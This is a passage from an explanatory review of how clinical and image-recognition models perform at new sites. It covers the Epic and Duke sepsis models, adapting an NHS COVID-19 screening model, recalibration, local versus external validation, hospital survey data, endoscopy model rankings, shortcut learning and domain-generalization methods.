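Wong and colleagues note that reported performance has generally been higher for Duke's Sepsis Watch and two other research models than for version 2, but the setting may explain part of the difference. All four Summa sites were emergency departments, so the Sepsis Watch results there don't cover the long, complicated inpatient stays that lowered Epic's results at Michigan. Version 2 also does best in emergency departments. In a separate study of emergency visits at MetroHealth, which Dutta and colleagues cite, it had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for version 1. Separating the effect of the model from that of the setting would require testing both models on the same patients with one definition of sepsis, which none of these studies did.

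The benefit of local training is also less certain than the advice to hospitals implies. At Tufts, version 2 without any local training had a per-stay AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5% at a sensitivity of 62%. These figures fall within the range of the four systems that trained it locally. Tufts used a different rule for choosing scores, and sepsis might be easier to predict in its patients, so local training may still have helped elsewhere. Tuttle and colleagues expect local training to improve the results at Tufts. A hospital could test whether it helps with fairly little effort by running the trained and untrained versions silently side by side, and could repeat the comparison later to see whether any advantage lasts. Mass General Brigham's weekly results showed no decline, but they cover less than six months.

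None of these validations measured whether the alarm improved patient outcomes. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model did, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of death from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from version 1. That study identified sepsis by billing codes, and a hospital paying more attention to sepsis may also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among its sepsis patients even if the alarm prevents no deaths.

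## Adjusting a COVID-19 screening model at each new hospital

The sepsis studies did not establish how much local training contributes. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, examined that step separately, using models that screen emergency patients for COVID-19. They applied models developed at one group of hospitals to patients at others, and compared three approaches: leaving the model unchanged, resetting only its decision threshold, and training it further on data from local patients.

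The data came from four NHS trusts (the public bodies that run hospitals in England) in Oxford, Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire. The model is a small neural network that takes five vital signs and twenty blood results and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have COVID-19. The researchers checked these scores against laboratory tests for the virus. They set each model's threshold to catch 85% of infected patients in the data used for tuning. Rapid lateral flow tests caught about 57% of infected patients among Oxford admissions.

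Oxford's training data came from patients seen before the pandemic and infected patients from the first wave, and its test data came from patients in the second wave. The other trusts each supplied data from a single period, with 60% of patients used for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing.

### A new threshold or new weights

To reset a threshold, a trust runs the imported model on local patients whose infection status it knows and picks the score that 85% of the infected ones exceed. Further training adjusts the imported model's weights in small steps on local patients, so the model keeps most of what it learned elsewhere. Yang and colleagues used half of each trust's training data for this, to imitate a hospital with few records. Each trust tried the models from the other three, and the table averages the results over those three models.

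| | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected patients in the test | 2,012 | 384 | 91 | 29 |
| Share of test patients infected | 8.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 12.3% |
| AUROC, unchanged or new threshold | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| AUROC, further training | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.925 |
| AUROC, the trust's own model | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.902 |
| Sensitivity, unchanged | 0.757 | 0.672 | 0.710 | 0.862 |
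| Sensitivity, new threshold | 0.804 | 0.792 | 0.883 | 0.862 |
| Sensitivity, further training | 0.814 | 0.801 | 0.861 | 0.862 |

Resetting the threshold accounted for most of the gain in sensitivity, though it can't improve the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. At Portsmouth, the imported models detected 67% of infected patients with their original thresholds and 79% with new ones, or about 46 more of the 384. Further training added one percentage point. At Birmingham, it detected two fewer infected patients than the new threshold alone. A lower threshold also flags more uninfected people.

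If the trusts had differed only in how common COVID-19 was, infected patients would have had the same distribution of scores everywhere, and a threshold that caught 85% of them at one trust would have caught about 85% at the next. The unchanged models caught far fewer at Portsmouth. Either infected patients' measurements looked different there, perhaps because of different laboratory analysers or a different mix of patients, or the original thresholds were unreliable. The Bedfordshire model's threshold, for example, was based on only 30 infected patients.

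The benefit of further training is harder to judge. It raised the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.020, but at the three larger trusts a model trained from scratch on all the local data did better still. The imported models outperformed the trust's own model only at Bedfordshire, which had 85 infected patients to train on. This fits the idea that importing a model helps most where local data are scarce, but the test included 29 infected patients, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

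Adding data from other hospitals can make a model perform worse. A model trained on data from all four trusts had a lower AUROC than the unmodified imported models everywhere except Birmingham, where the two were similar. *Improving the performance of machine learning algorithms for health outcomes predictions* compared eight training strategies for predicting COVID-19 deaths at 18 Brazilian hospitals. Training on a hospital's own patients worked best at 11 of them, and adding patients from other regions slightly reduced accuracy overall.

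Yang and colleagues consider all three methods clinically effective because at least 95.9% of the patients the models cleared were uninfected. This is a weak test when few patients are infected. At Birmingham, a rule that cleared every patient would have been right 95.6% of the time.

Even the "unchanged" models relied on some local data. Before scoring a patient, the software fills in missing measurements with the median and rescales each measurement by its average and spread. Yang and colleagues computed these figures from the receiving trust's own test patients because they assumed developers would not share the original figures. This rescaling removes some differences between sites, such as those caused by an analyser that reads uniformly high. A hospital that used the developer's original scaling might get worse results.

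The three options therefore need different amounts of local data. Using the model unchanged requires data from a batch of local patients for the rescaling, but not their outcomes, so a hospital could start before seeing its first COVID-19 case. Setting a new threshold requires patients with known outcomes, especially infected patients. Further training requires more such patients, as well as access to the model's internal structure and weights. Yang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could start with the unchanged model and adjust it gradually as cases accumulate.

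### Correcting the probabilities

A new threshold is enough if staff only need a yes or no. If they use the probability itself, for example to weigh the risk of sending a patient home, the hospital has to recalibrate the model. The usual methods work on the log-odds of each prediction p,

L = ln[p / (1 − p)].

The simplest correction shifts the intercept by adding the same constant a to every patient's log-odds. The hospital chooses a so that the average predicted risk equals the observed frequency. This corrects a model whose predicted risks are consistently too high or too low.

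If high predictions are too high and low predictions too low, the hospital also needs to rescale the scores. It fits a logistic regression to local outcomes with L as the only input, which gives new log-odds of a + bL. The slope b is below 1 when the original predictions were too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues give a pooled slope of 0.50 for the COVID-19 mortality model tested on 24 cohorts. With that slope and an intercept a of 0, a prediction of 80% becomes 67%, and a prediction of 20% becomes 33%. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces the straight line with steps that can only rise with the score, but it needs more data to place them reliably.

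None of these corrections changes the order in which the model ranks patients, so they can't fix poor ranking. To improve the ranking, the hospital has to refit the model by re-estimating the weights of its inputs and perhaps adding new inputs.

In *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial model from one Dutch university hospital at another. The model estimates the chance that a patient leaving intensive care will return or die within seven days. Its AUROC was 0.78 in Amsterdam, where it was developed, and 0.72 in Leiden. Isotonic regression brought its probabilities into line with the outcomes in Leiden, but the model still ranked patients by risk poorly. Refitting it on Leiden patients from 2011 to 2015 raised the AUROC to 0.79 on patients from 2018 and 2019, and adding two more years of training data did not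 improve it further. The Leiden team also added inputs on severity of illness and ICU specialty, so local data may not account for all of the improvement. At a risk threshold of 5%, refitting raised the net benefit from about 0.030 to 0.035, equivalent to five more true positives per 1,000 discharges with no extra false alarms.

Other models have gained far more from local retraining. De Hond and colleagues cite two, one for hospital admissions and one for collapsed lungs on X-rays, whose AUROCs rose from about 0.60 to about 0.90. But refitting can't recover accuracy that a model loses because the local patients are more alike. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the development and new patients raised it to 0.68, which suggests that about a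 third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike.

### When only the frequency has changed

Under label shift, a hospital can work out the correct intercept without any individual outcomes. It needs only the frequency of the disease in the source, π_S, and in its own patients, π_T. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of disease equal the odds in the population multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the patient's findings are among people with the disease than among people without it. Label shift leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, so the hospital can replace the old population odds with its own:

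new odds = p/(1 − p) × [π_T/(1 − π_T)] / [π_S/(1 − π_S)].

Suppose a model was developed in a population where 10% of patients were infected, but only 2% are infected at the new hospital. The model gives a patient there a risk of 0.30, which is odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.429. The population odds of infection fall from 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 to 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, so the patient's odds are multiplied by 0.0204/0.111 = 0.184. This gives adjusted odds of 0.079 and a probability of 0.079/1.079, or about 0.073. On the log-odds scale, the adjustment subtracts 1.69 from every prediction.

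The correction can also raise a patient's estimated risk. Yang and colleagues trained the Oxford model on a sample in which about 5% of patients were infected, but 12% were infected in Bedfordshire. If the scores were well calibrated and nothing else differed, an Oxford score of 0.30 would correspond to a risk of just over 50% in Bedfordshire.

The calculation fails under outcome shift because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, whereas different patients' risks may have changed by different amounts or in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.30 to two equally large groups, one with fever and one with abnormal blood counts. At the new hospital, the true risk is 0.50 in the first group and 0.10 in the second. The overall infection rate is still 30%, so the calculation leaves the predictions unchanged. The model also looks well calibrated, since 30% of the patients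 with a score of 0.30 are infected. Rescaling the scores can't help, because any function of the score gives both groups the same value. The hospital would find the error only by comparing predictions with outcomes in each group separately, and would have to refit the model to remove it.

### Testing at every site, and repeating the test

Finding the faults in both the COVID-19 and the intensive care models required outcomes from the new hospital. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) conclude that hospitals should stop treating a test elsewhere as decisive. They want each hospital to validate a model on its own patients before using it, and to repeat the test at intervals for as long as the model is in use. Clifton, one of the researchers behind the NHS study, co-wrote the paper.

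They point out that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, and that vendors then sell the model to hospitals quite unlike those in the data. They add that many models use "operational" inputs, which describe how a hospital delivers care. They would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, care and record-keeping differ so much between those places.

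Under this proposal, a hospital first runs the model on past records. It then runs the model silently on current patients, compares the scores with the outcomes, and fine-tunes the model on the same data. After launch, the hospital keeps measuring performance and updates the model when necessary, as technology companies already do with theirs.

Van Calster and colleagues argue from similar facts that no prediction model is ever validated once and for all, because patients vary between places, measurements vary, and both change over time. A test at one site in one period shows only how the model performs under those conditions. Measurement can vary even for a simple yes-or-no question. In one study of women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted. Good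 results at dozens of sites would be reassuring but would not guarantee good results at the next one.

The two groups disagree about the value of external validation. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before a hospital adopts a model, but they also want more external studies at many sites, so that researchers can measure how much performance varies. Youssef and colleagues write in *All models are local* (2023), a longer version of their paper, that external validation "may not even be necessary or critical". By contrast, guidance from Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, describes external validation studies as important but often neglected, and explains how to conduct them.

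### Few patients, late outcomes and changed treatment

Testing the model at every hospital is difficult because many see too few cases. If a model's true sensitivity is s and the test includes n infected patients, the measured sensitivity will usually fall within 1.96 × √[s(1 − s)/n] of s. For a sensitivity of 85%, that margin is 13 percentage points with Bedfordshire's 29 infected patients, 7 points with 100 and 5 points with 200. Even a test that follows the rule of thumb of 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome category therefore leaves a good deal of uncertainty. At Birmingham's infection rate, a hospital would need about 2,300 visits to see 100 infected patients.

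Bedfordshire had 144 infected patients, enough for a modest test of an unchanged model. Using some to train the model and others to choose a threshold left too few to check the result. Each patient used to adjust a model locally is one fewer for validating it, so a small hospital may be better off changing only the threshold or the intercept. Youssef and colleagues say that even small amounts of local data can help to adapt a model. They may be right, but showing that the adaptation worked takes more data.

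Repeating the test makes the shortage of events worse. The Leiden data contained 577 readmissions or deaths over nine years, or about 64 a year, so a yearly check there would fall short of even the lower minimum of 100. If two successive checks included 100 events each, their sensitivities could differ by up to 10 percentage points by chance. A hospital could wait longer between checks to collect more events, but it would take longer to notice a real decline.

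For such hospitals, results from many other sites may be the best evidence available, which is a good reason to keep external validation alongside the local test. *All models are local* considers a similar objection, that a hospital without data could rely on a model validated on a sufficiently similar population. It responds that there is no validated way to measure similarity between populations, and that two hospitals with similar patients may still have different workflows and equipment. It recommends a pilot phase instead. A pilot would catch a badly broken model, but it can't estimate performance precisely from a handful of events.

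The method is also limited when outcomes take a long time to observe. The Leiden model needs only seven days of follow-up, but any test of a model that predicts death within a year has to use data from patients seen at least a year ago.

Successful treatment can make a useful model appear to overestimate risk, so a hospital that automatically updates the model after each validation can make it worse. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk, and the hospital gives a preventive treatment to everyone above 30%. If the treatment halves the risk, only 20% of the group will have the event the model predicts. Recalibrating the model on these outcomes would lower the group's predictions to 20%. Staff would then stop treating these patients, and their risk would return to 40%. The underlying difficulty, which Van Calster and colleagues describe, is that nobody observes what would have happened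 without the treatment.

COVID-19 screening largely avoids this, because acting on the score can't change whether a patient arrived infected. But screening could still distort the records if a hospital stopped giving laboratory tests to patients whom the model had cleared. The hospital would no longer find the infections the model missed, and the measured sensitivity would rise towards 100%.

Vendors also control how much a hospital can adjust a model. Resetting a threshold or recalibrating requires only the scores, but further training requires the weights, or a vendor who offers local training, as Epic now does. When de Hond and colleagues wrote, a developer could obtain a European CE mark or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration without reporting how a model performed at other sites or whether it needed retraining there. If every hospital retrains its copy, each copy becomes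 a separate model that someone has to test and approve.

### What US hospitals report doing

In May and June 2026, the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, and the research firm KLAS interviewed 27 leaders of US healthcare organisations. According to TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*, 93% of them (25 of 27) said their organisations had deployed AI tools from outside suppliers, and 92% of those organisations (23 of 25) had evaluated the tools.

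"Evaluated" covers a wide range of practices. Some organisations ran formal test cases with the vendor, while others ran a limited pilot or compared the tool's output with a person's. Some leaders took validation to mean checking that a workflow functioned, and others tracking accuracy, bias and safety over time. Only 11 of 25 had a data platform or other environment for testing outside tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey: Health System AI Validation Methods Vary Widely*. Some leaders also found it difficult to validate tools that were built into a vendor's platform or that they couldn't easily run on their own data.

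The figures are very imprecise, because even if the 25 respondents had been a random sample, 11 of 25 would be compatible with about 27% to 63% of organisations nationally. The tools most often mentioned were for clinical documentation and billing, so the answers may have little relevance to models that predict illness. The sponsor also has an interest in the subject, since the announcement by UPMC (2026) presents its own platform for testing outside AI models.

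Larger but older surveys give more reliable figures on predictive models. ASTP, the US government's health technology office, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems in 2024. Of those hospitals, 82% evaluated its accuracy and 79% evaluated or monitored it after launch, according to Healthcare Dive's report on the same analysis. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives lower figures for that year, with 71% evaluating accuracy for all or most of their models and 58% monitoring them after launch. Hospitals that evaluated only some of their models may explain part of the difference in the accuracy evaluation figures.

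A hospital can also evaluate accuracy without using its own patients' data. In an earlier study in *Health Affairs*, which Healthcare Dive summarises, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them on their own data. Hospitals were more likely to have done so if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had developed their own models.

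## Choosing and training image models for clinics and warehouses not yet seen

A hospital can test a finished model on its own patients, but developers have to choose that model from many candidates before they know which hospitals will use it. They usually pick the one with the best score on held-out data from the source domain. Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, checked how well this works for video capsule endoscopy. The patient swallows a capsule containing a camera, and software sorts the frames by what they show, such as bleeding or an ulcer.

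Hanson and Jha took 11 image networks already trained on general images and trained each one further on Kvasir-Capsule, a Norwegian dataset, using the same recipe. Kvasir comes in two halves, with all frames from a given video in the same half, so they trained on each half and tested on the other. They then ran the trained models, unchanged, on images from Germany (the Galar dataset) and Delhi (the test set of the Capsule Vision 2024 challenge, or CV2024).

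All three tests used only the eight categories that the datasets share. The researchers ranked the models by macro F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages these scores, so a rare type of lesion counts as much as the normal category.

| | Kvasir | CV2024 | Galar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of test images | One hospital in Norway | One hospital in Delhi | A hospital and a practice in Germany |
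| Capsule | Olympus | Not reported | Olympus and PillCam |
| Rank of Swin-B | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Rank of ConvNeXt-Base | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Rank of FocalNet-Base | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The Kvasir ranking predicted the Galar ranking fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). It predicted the CV2024 ranking poorly (0.19), and the CV2024 and Galar rankings also agreed only weakly (0.26). FocalNet-Base came eighth on Kvasir but second on Galar, the German dataset, so a developer who tested only the top five Kvasir models elsewhere would have missed it.

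External validation at one site would not have been enough to choose a model. A developer who tested only on Galar would have chosen Swin-B and concluded that the source ranking was reliable, while one who tested only on CV2024 would have chosen ConvNeXt-Base, which ranked ninth on Galar. Galar includes footage from the same Olympus capsule as Kvasir, which might explain why the rankings on those two datasets agree. But a developer who doesn't know what a future clinic will be like can't tell which result applies to it. Hanson and Jha therefore recommend reporting how stable a ranking is across several independent test sets.

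With only 11 models, these correlations are imprecise. The 0.70 is compatible with a true value of about 0.1 to 0.9, and the 0.19 with about −0.5 to 0.7, so Kvasir may not predict Galar better than CV2024. Even scores on the two halves of Kvasir correlated at only 0.57. The fall in performance is much clearer, because Swin-B's score dropped from 0.312 on Kvasir to 0.190 in Delhi, while repeating training with a different random seed typically changed a score by about 0.01.

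Hanson and Jha also trained 11 versions of two of the networks on CV2024's own training images. Across these 11 models, the rank correlation between scores on Delhi and Galar was −0.21. But eight of them scored between 0.287 and 0.297 on Galar, so their order there is largely chance.

### When source accuracy predicts target accuracy

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour rules to deep networks. They tested each model on held-out data from its training source and on data from a shifted target. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points fell close to a line in most of their comparisons.

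The line is straight only after a transformation. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. In its simplest form, the relation is

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ k × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy).

If k is 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy in the source has about 81.5% in the target, and a model with 95% has about 87.5%, so the model that is more accurate in the source is still more accurate in the target.

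The line often fit very closely. Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of ten kinds of object, it explained 99.7% of the variation in transformed accuracy on a newly collected test set. Among 162 models that classified satellite images, it explained 98.4% of the variation on images from later years. The fit was looser for wildlife photos from new cameras, where the line explained 88% of the variation among pretrained models.

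Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simplified case in which the images of each class form a round cloud in a space with very many dimensions, and a shift moves the clouds in a random direction. A random direction in such a space is nearly at right angles to the one along which any given model separates the classes, so the move barely affects the models. The shift can also bring the clouds closer together or spread them out, which affects every linear model in the same way and determines k.

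The explanation fails if the direction of the shift is related to what the models have learned. Miller and colleagues give the example of an adversary who knows the models and chooses the shift based on that knowledge. A new hospital could have a similar effect by accident, if the models rely on a mark that its scanners don't leave.

The line also covers models that range from poor to excellent, but a developer usually chooses among good models that lie close together on it. Small departures from the line can change the order of these models, so the line can fit hundreds of models closely and still predict the ranking of a few strong candidates poorly.

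In Camelyon17, one of the datasets that Miller and colleagues studied, there was no linear relationship between models' accuracy on the source data and their accuracy on new data. The task is to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, and the hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one.

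*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a trade-off in the same data. The researchers took ten pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the training data. In nearly every network, further passes raised accuracy on the source hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The trade-off was no longer visible when the researchers pooled the ten networks and kept only the models trained for ten passes. They argue that earlier studies missed such patterns by comparing too narrow a selection of models. They also found inverse relations between source accuracy and accuracy on new domains in four of five other datasets. In these cases, a developer who stops training when source accuracy peaks will miss a model that would have worked better at the new site.

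### Failures hidden in an average

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, studied datasets where target accuracy seems to rise linearly with source accuracy. Their method, OODSelect, searches the target data for a large subset on which the models with higher source accuracy do worse. They trained 1,800 chest X-ray models on images from four datasets and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 across all the target images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000.

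A search for bad cases will usually find some, so the researchers used one group of models to choose the images and another to measure the correlation. Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so the selected images aren't simply the hardest ones. The X-ray models that did better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the area around the heart). The size of the problem varies widely between datasets. In one dataset, where models trained on photos, paintings and cartoons are tested on sketches, the largest such subset was only 6% of the target data.

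In MIT News's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. Models that do better on the source data tend to do worse on such a subset, but the best one is not necessarily the worst there.

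A model's accuracy for the group it serves worst may not follow the line either. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined data from several sources in which the link between source and outcome changed after training. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy before the change did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after it. The size of the change was a much better predictor. As of 2026, the line is a common pattern, but developers can't assume it will hold at a new site, and checking it directly requires labelled images from that site.

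### Marks of the hospital or the camera

An inverse relation can arise when models rely on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the outcome in the source data but isn't part of it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on photos of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may label any animal on grass a cow. In the hip-fracture study described earlier, the shortcuts were the scanner and the priority of the X-ray order. According to InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, researchers led by Dartmouth Health trained models that could "predict" from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Knee X-rays don't contain this information, so the models presumably used other differences between the images, such as where they were taken.

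A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how a shortcut can mislead a developer. A model could classify objects by shape, which was right about 85% of the time, or by colour. In one setting, colour matched the correct class in 98% of training cases but only 2% of test cases. Ordinary training produced a model that relied on colour and had nearly 99% accuracy on the training data but 14% on the test data. A model restricted to shape stayed near 85% on both. A developer who compared them only on training data would have seen the colour-based model ahead by about 14 percentage points.

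Few real sites reverse a shortcut completely, but a partial change can also reduce accuracy. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) strengthened the link between colour and vehicle type in the training images. Truck detection improved by 4.2% on images with the same bias but fell by 21% on images without it.

Models can also learn shortcuts they don't need. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that standard training can produce models that rely on the background even when the task is easy to learn without it. Training on huge collections of images and text doesn't remove the problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that the best large vision-language model of the time scored 37.9% on a test built around shortcuts, though newer models may do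 better.

### Keeping whole sites out of development

With a random split, such shortcuts still work on the test data, and images of the same patient often end up in both the training and test data. WILDS, a 2021 collection of benchmark datasets, helped establish splits by site and period instead. Its test tumour slides come from a hospital absent from the training data, and its test wildlife photos come from cameras in new locations. Its satellite models are trained on images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018.

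The held-out site must also play no part in choosing the model. If a developer tries 50 settings and keeps the one that does best at a given hospital, the model is partly tuned to that hospital and its score there is too favourable. With five hospitals, the developer could train on three, use the fourth to choose the settings and decide when to stop training, and test once on the fifth. The developer can then rotate the roles, as in internal-external cross-validation. This leaves less training data in each round, and five hospitals still give only five examples of how sites can differ.

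Dataset names don't always show whether a site is new to a model. CV2024's training data include Kvasir images and some images of ulcers and worms from the same Delhi institution that supplied its test set. That institution is therefore a new site for a model trained only on Kvasir, but not entirely new for one trained on CV2024.

### Two scores for robustness

Tests at several sites produce many numbers, and a small drop in performance can simply mean that the model was never good. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, propose two scores that separate these possibilities. Their models predict the paths of vehicles and do not classify images, but the scores work with any measure of error. Each one compares the model's error, M, with a reference error, R, on familiar and on shifted data:

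score = √[(R_familiar / M_familiar) × (R_shifted / M_shifted)].

They average the result over several error measures. A score above 1 means the model did better than the reference. For the quality score, the reference is a naive model that knows only the vehicle's own past path. For the stability score, the reference is the same type of model trained and tested on a random split, without the shift.

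In one test, the researchers held out the 15% of traffic scenes most relevant to safety. A model called Wayformer makes six predictions for each vehicle, and the best of them missed the final position by an average of 2.11 metres in familiar scenes and 2.36 metres in the held-out ones. The naive model missed by 10.96 and 11.29 metres. For this error measure, Wayformer's quality score is √(5.19 × 4.79), or about 5.0. With a random split, Wayformer missed by 2.31 and 2.33 metres, so its stability score is √(1.09 × 0.99), or about 1.04.

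The models ranked in nearly opposite orders on the two scores. A developer who looked only at stability would have chosen the naive model, which was the most stable, at 1.03 averaged over the study's three kinds of shift, but by far the least accurate at predicting positions.

The stability score can hide a model's higher error in unfamiliar scenes. Wayformer scored above 1 even though its error was 11% higher in the held-out scenes than in the familiar ones. Holding out the difficult scenes had made the familiar ones easier, and that gain offset the loss in the formula. The score also partly measures how hard the scenes are, because the shifted and random splits use different test scenes.

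A cleaner comparison for a new hospital would test two versions of a model on the same images, one trained with that hospital's data and one without. The endoscopy study allows a rough version of this. Swin-B scored 0.190 on the Delhi images after training on Kvasir and 0.260 after training on CV2024's broader collection, although the training recipe also differed.

### Making a warehouse look like the laboratory

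Developers can sometimes reduce the shift by controlling how a new site takes images. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*, tried this at Amazon on lifts that use forks to move goods between floors. They wanted to train a model on images from a laboratory lift and use it to find deformed forks in warehouses, without labelling any warehouse images.

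Their system first locates the parts of a fork's tines, then uses fixed rules to check the spacing and alignment. In the laboratory, the team compared several camera positions and chose a head-on view from the floor, so that each picture showed a single fork against the wall of the lift, a background that warehouses were likely to share. Software monitored a small area of the video and took a picture when a passing fork changed that area, so the forks appeared in roughly the same position each time.

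The first warehouse, Facility B, had two lifts side by side. On one, the lowest fork position was about a metre above the floor, too high for the floor camera. Maintenance staff might also need to remove equipment from above that camera. The team moved the camera to a spot like those used for security cameras and adjusted the trigger area so that the forks still looked similar to those in the training images. Two forks now appeared in each picture, so the team added rules to handle both.

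At Facility A, wiring blocked the floor position, and fisheye cameras mounted on the wiring couldn't capture some parts of the forks. The backgrounds also varied so much that the team estimated it would need more than 100,000 training images. The team reported no working model for that site.

| Model | Detection score in the laboratory | False-positive rate at Facility B |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9% | 36.6% |
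| RTMDet | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 6.6% |

Grounding DINO did far better than the other two models at Facility B without retraining, although the team had expected all three to perform similarly because their laboratory scores were so close. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its transformer architecture, since the other two are convolutional networks. Three models are too few to establish that, and in the endoscopy study a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Base, came first in Delhi.

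The 6.6% is also of limited value as evidence. For each model, the false-positive rate and the accuracy add up to 100%, which suggests that all 1,089 test images showed normal forks. If so, a system that never raised an alarm would have had perfect accuracy, and the test didn't measure whether Grounding DINO would catch a deformed fork. The images came from only 20 forks on one lift. The team also didn't compare the redesigned camera set-up with a simpler one at the same site, so we don't know how much the redesign contributed.

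Liu and colleagues propose flagging a fork only after two or more alarms, which they expect to eliminate false positives. They haven't tested the rule, and as stated it would probably fail. The test included about 54 images per fork. If errors were independent and occurred in 6.6% of images, about nine in ten normal forks would trigger at least two false alarms. Requiring two alarms in a row would work better, but not if the model keeps making the same mistake on the same fork.

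### Training for sites that developers can't control

A company that owns its warehouses can move the cameras, but a developer of endoscopy software usually cannot control which capsule cameras clinics buy. The alternative is to change how the model learns. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the source images.

Training for invariance adds a penalty when the network's internal representation of an image differs systematically between sites. This is the alignment discussed earlier, and it has the same weaknesses. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested such methods on datasets with strong shortcuts and found that some did worse than ordinary training. The researchers explain that matching the overall distribution of images can align the backgrounds instead of the objects. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization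 Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) reports that many methods achieved invariance across the training sites but not at unseen ones. Removing all information about the site can also be a mistake. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that some of it helps in new settings. For example, knowing the type of scanner might help a model interpret brightness correctly.

Another approach minimises the error for the worst-performing group instead of the average:

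minimise over models h: max over groups g of the average error of h in g.

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of the correct label and the shortcut feature. Suppose 1,000 photos consist of 475 cows on grass, 475 camels on sand, 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass. A model that uses only the background is right 95% of the time but always wrong in the two small groups. A model that uses the animal and is right 90% of the time in every group has a lower average accuracy, so ordinary training favours the first model, while minimising the worst group's error favours the second. However, the developer has to know about the shortcut and label it in the training images. If the data contain no cows on sand, the method has no examples from that group with which to correct the model.

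*Distributionally Robust Classification* proposes a method that prepares a model for a range of plausible target distributions. The researchers report that it improved target accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9% on bird photos with misleading backgrounds, 49.5% on photos of faces and 6.6% on coloured digits. But the method needs unlabelled images from the target, so developers can't use it until they know the site.

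Developers can also rotate, recolour or otherwise alter the training images to make them more varied. Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021) found that once ordinary training included altered images, the benefit of adding more specialised methods almost always disappeared. Altered images don't guarantee good results at a new site, however. In the tumour data, Miller and colleagues found that strong alterations reduced but did not eliminate the variation between models at the new hospital.

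The right alterations may also depend on the target. When Hanson and Jha randomly changed the colour channels of the training images, one network's score rose from 0.290 to 0.313 on Galar but fell from 0.227 to 0.206 in Delhi. These differences are about twice the usual variation between runs, so they could be partly due to chance.

### Why ordinary training was hard to beat

By 2020, researchers had proposed many training methods for unseen sites, but they had tested them with different datasets, networks and rules for choosing the final model. That year, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced a test suite called DomainBed and used it to compare the methods under common conditions. They found that carefully tuned ordinary training was hard to beat. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had still found no method that consistently outperformed ordinary training on DomainBed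 and WILDS.

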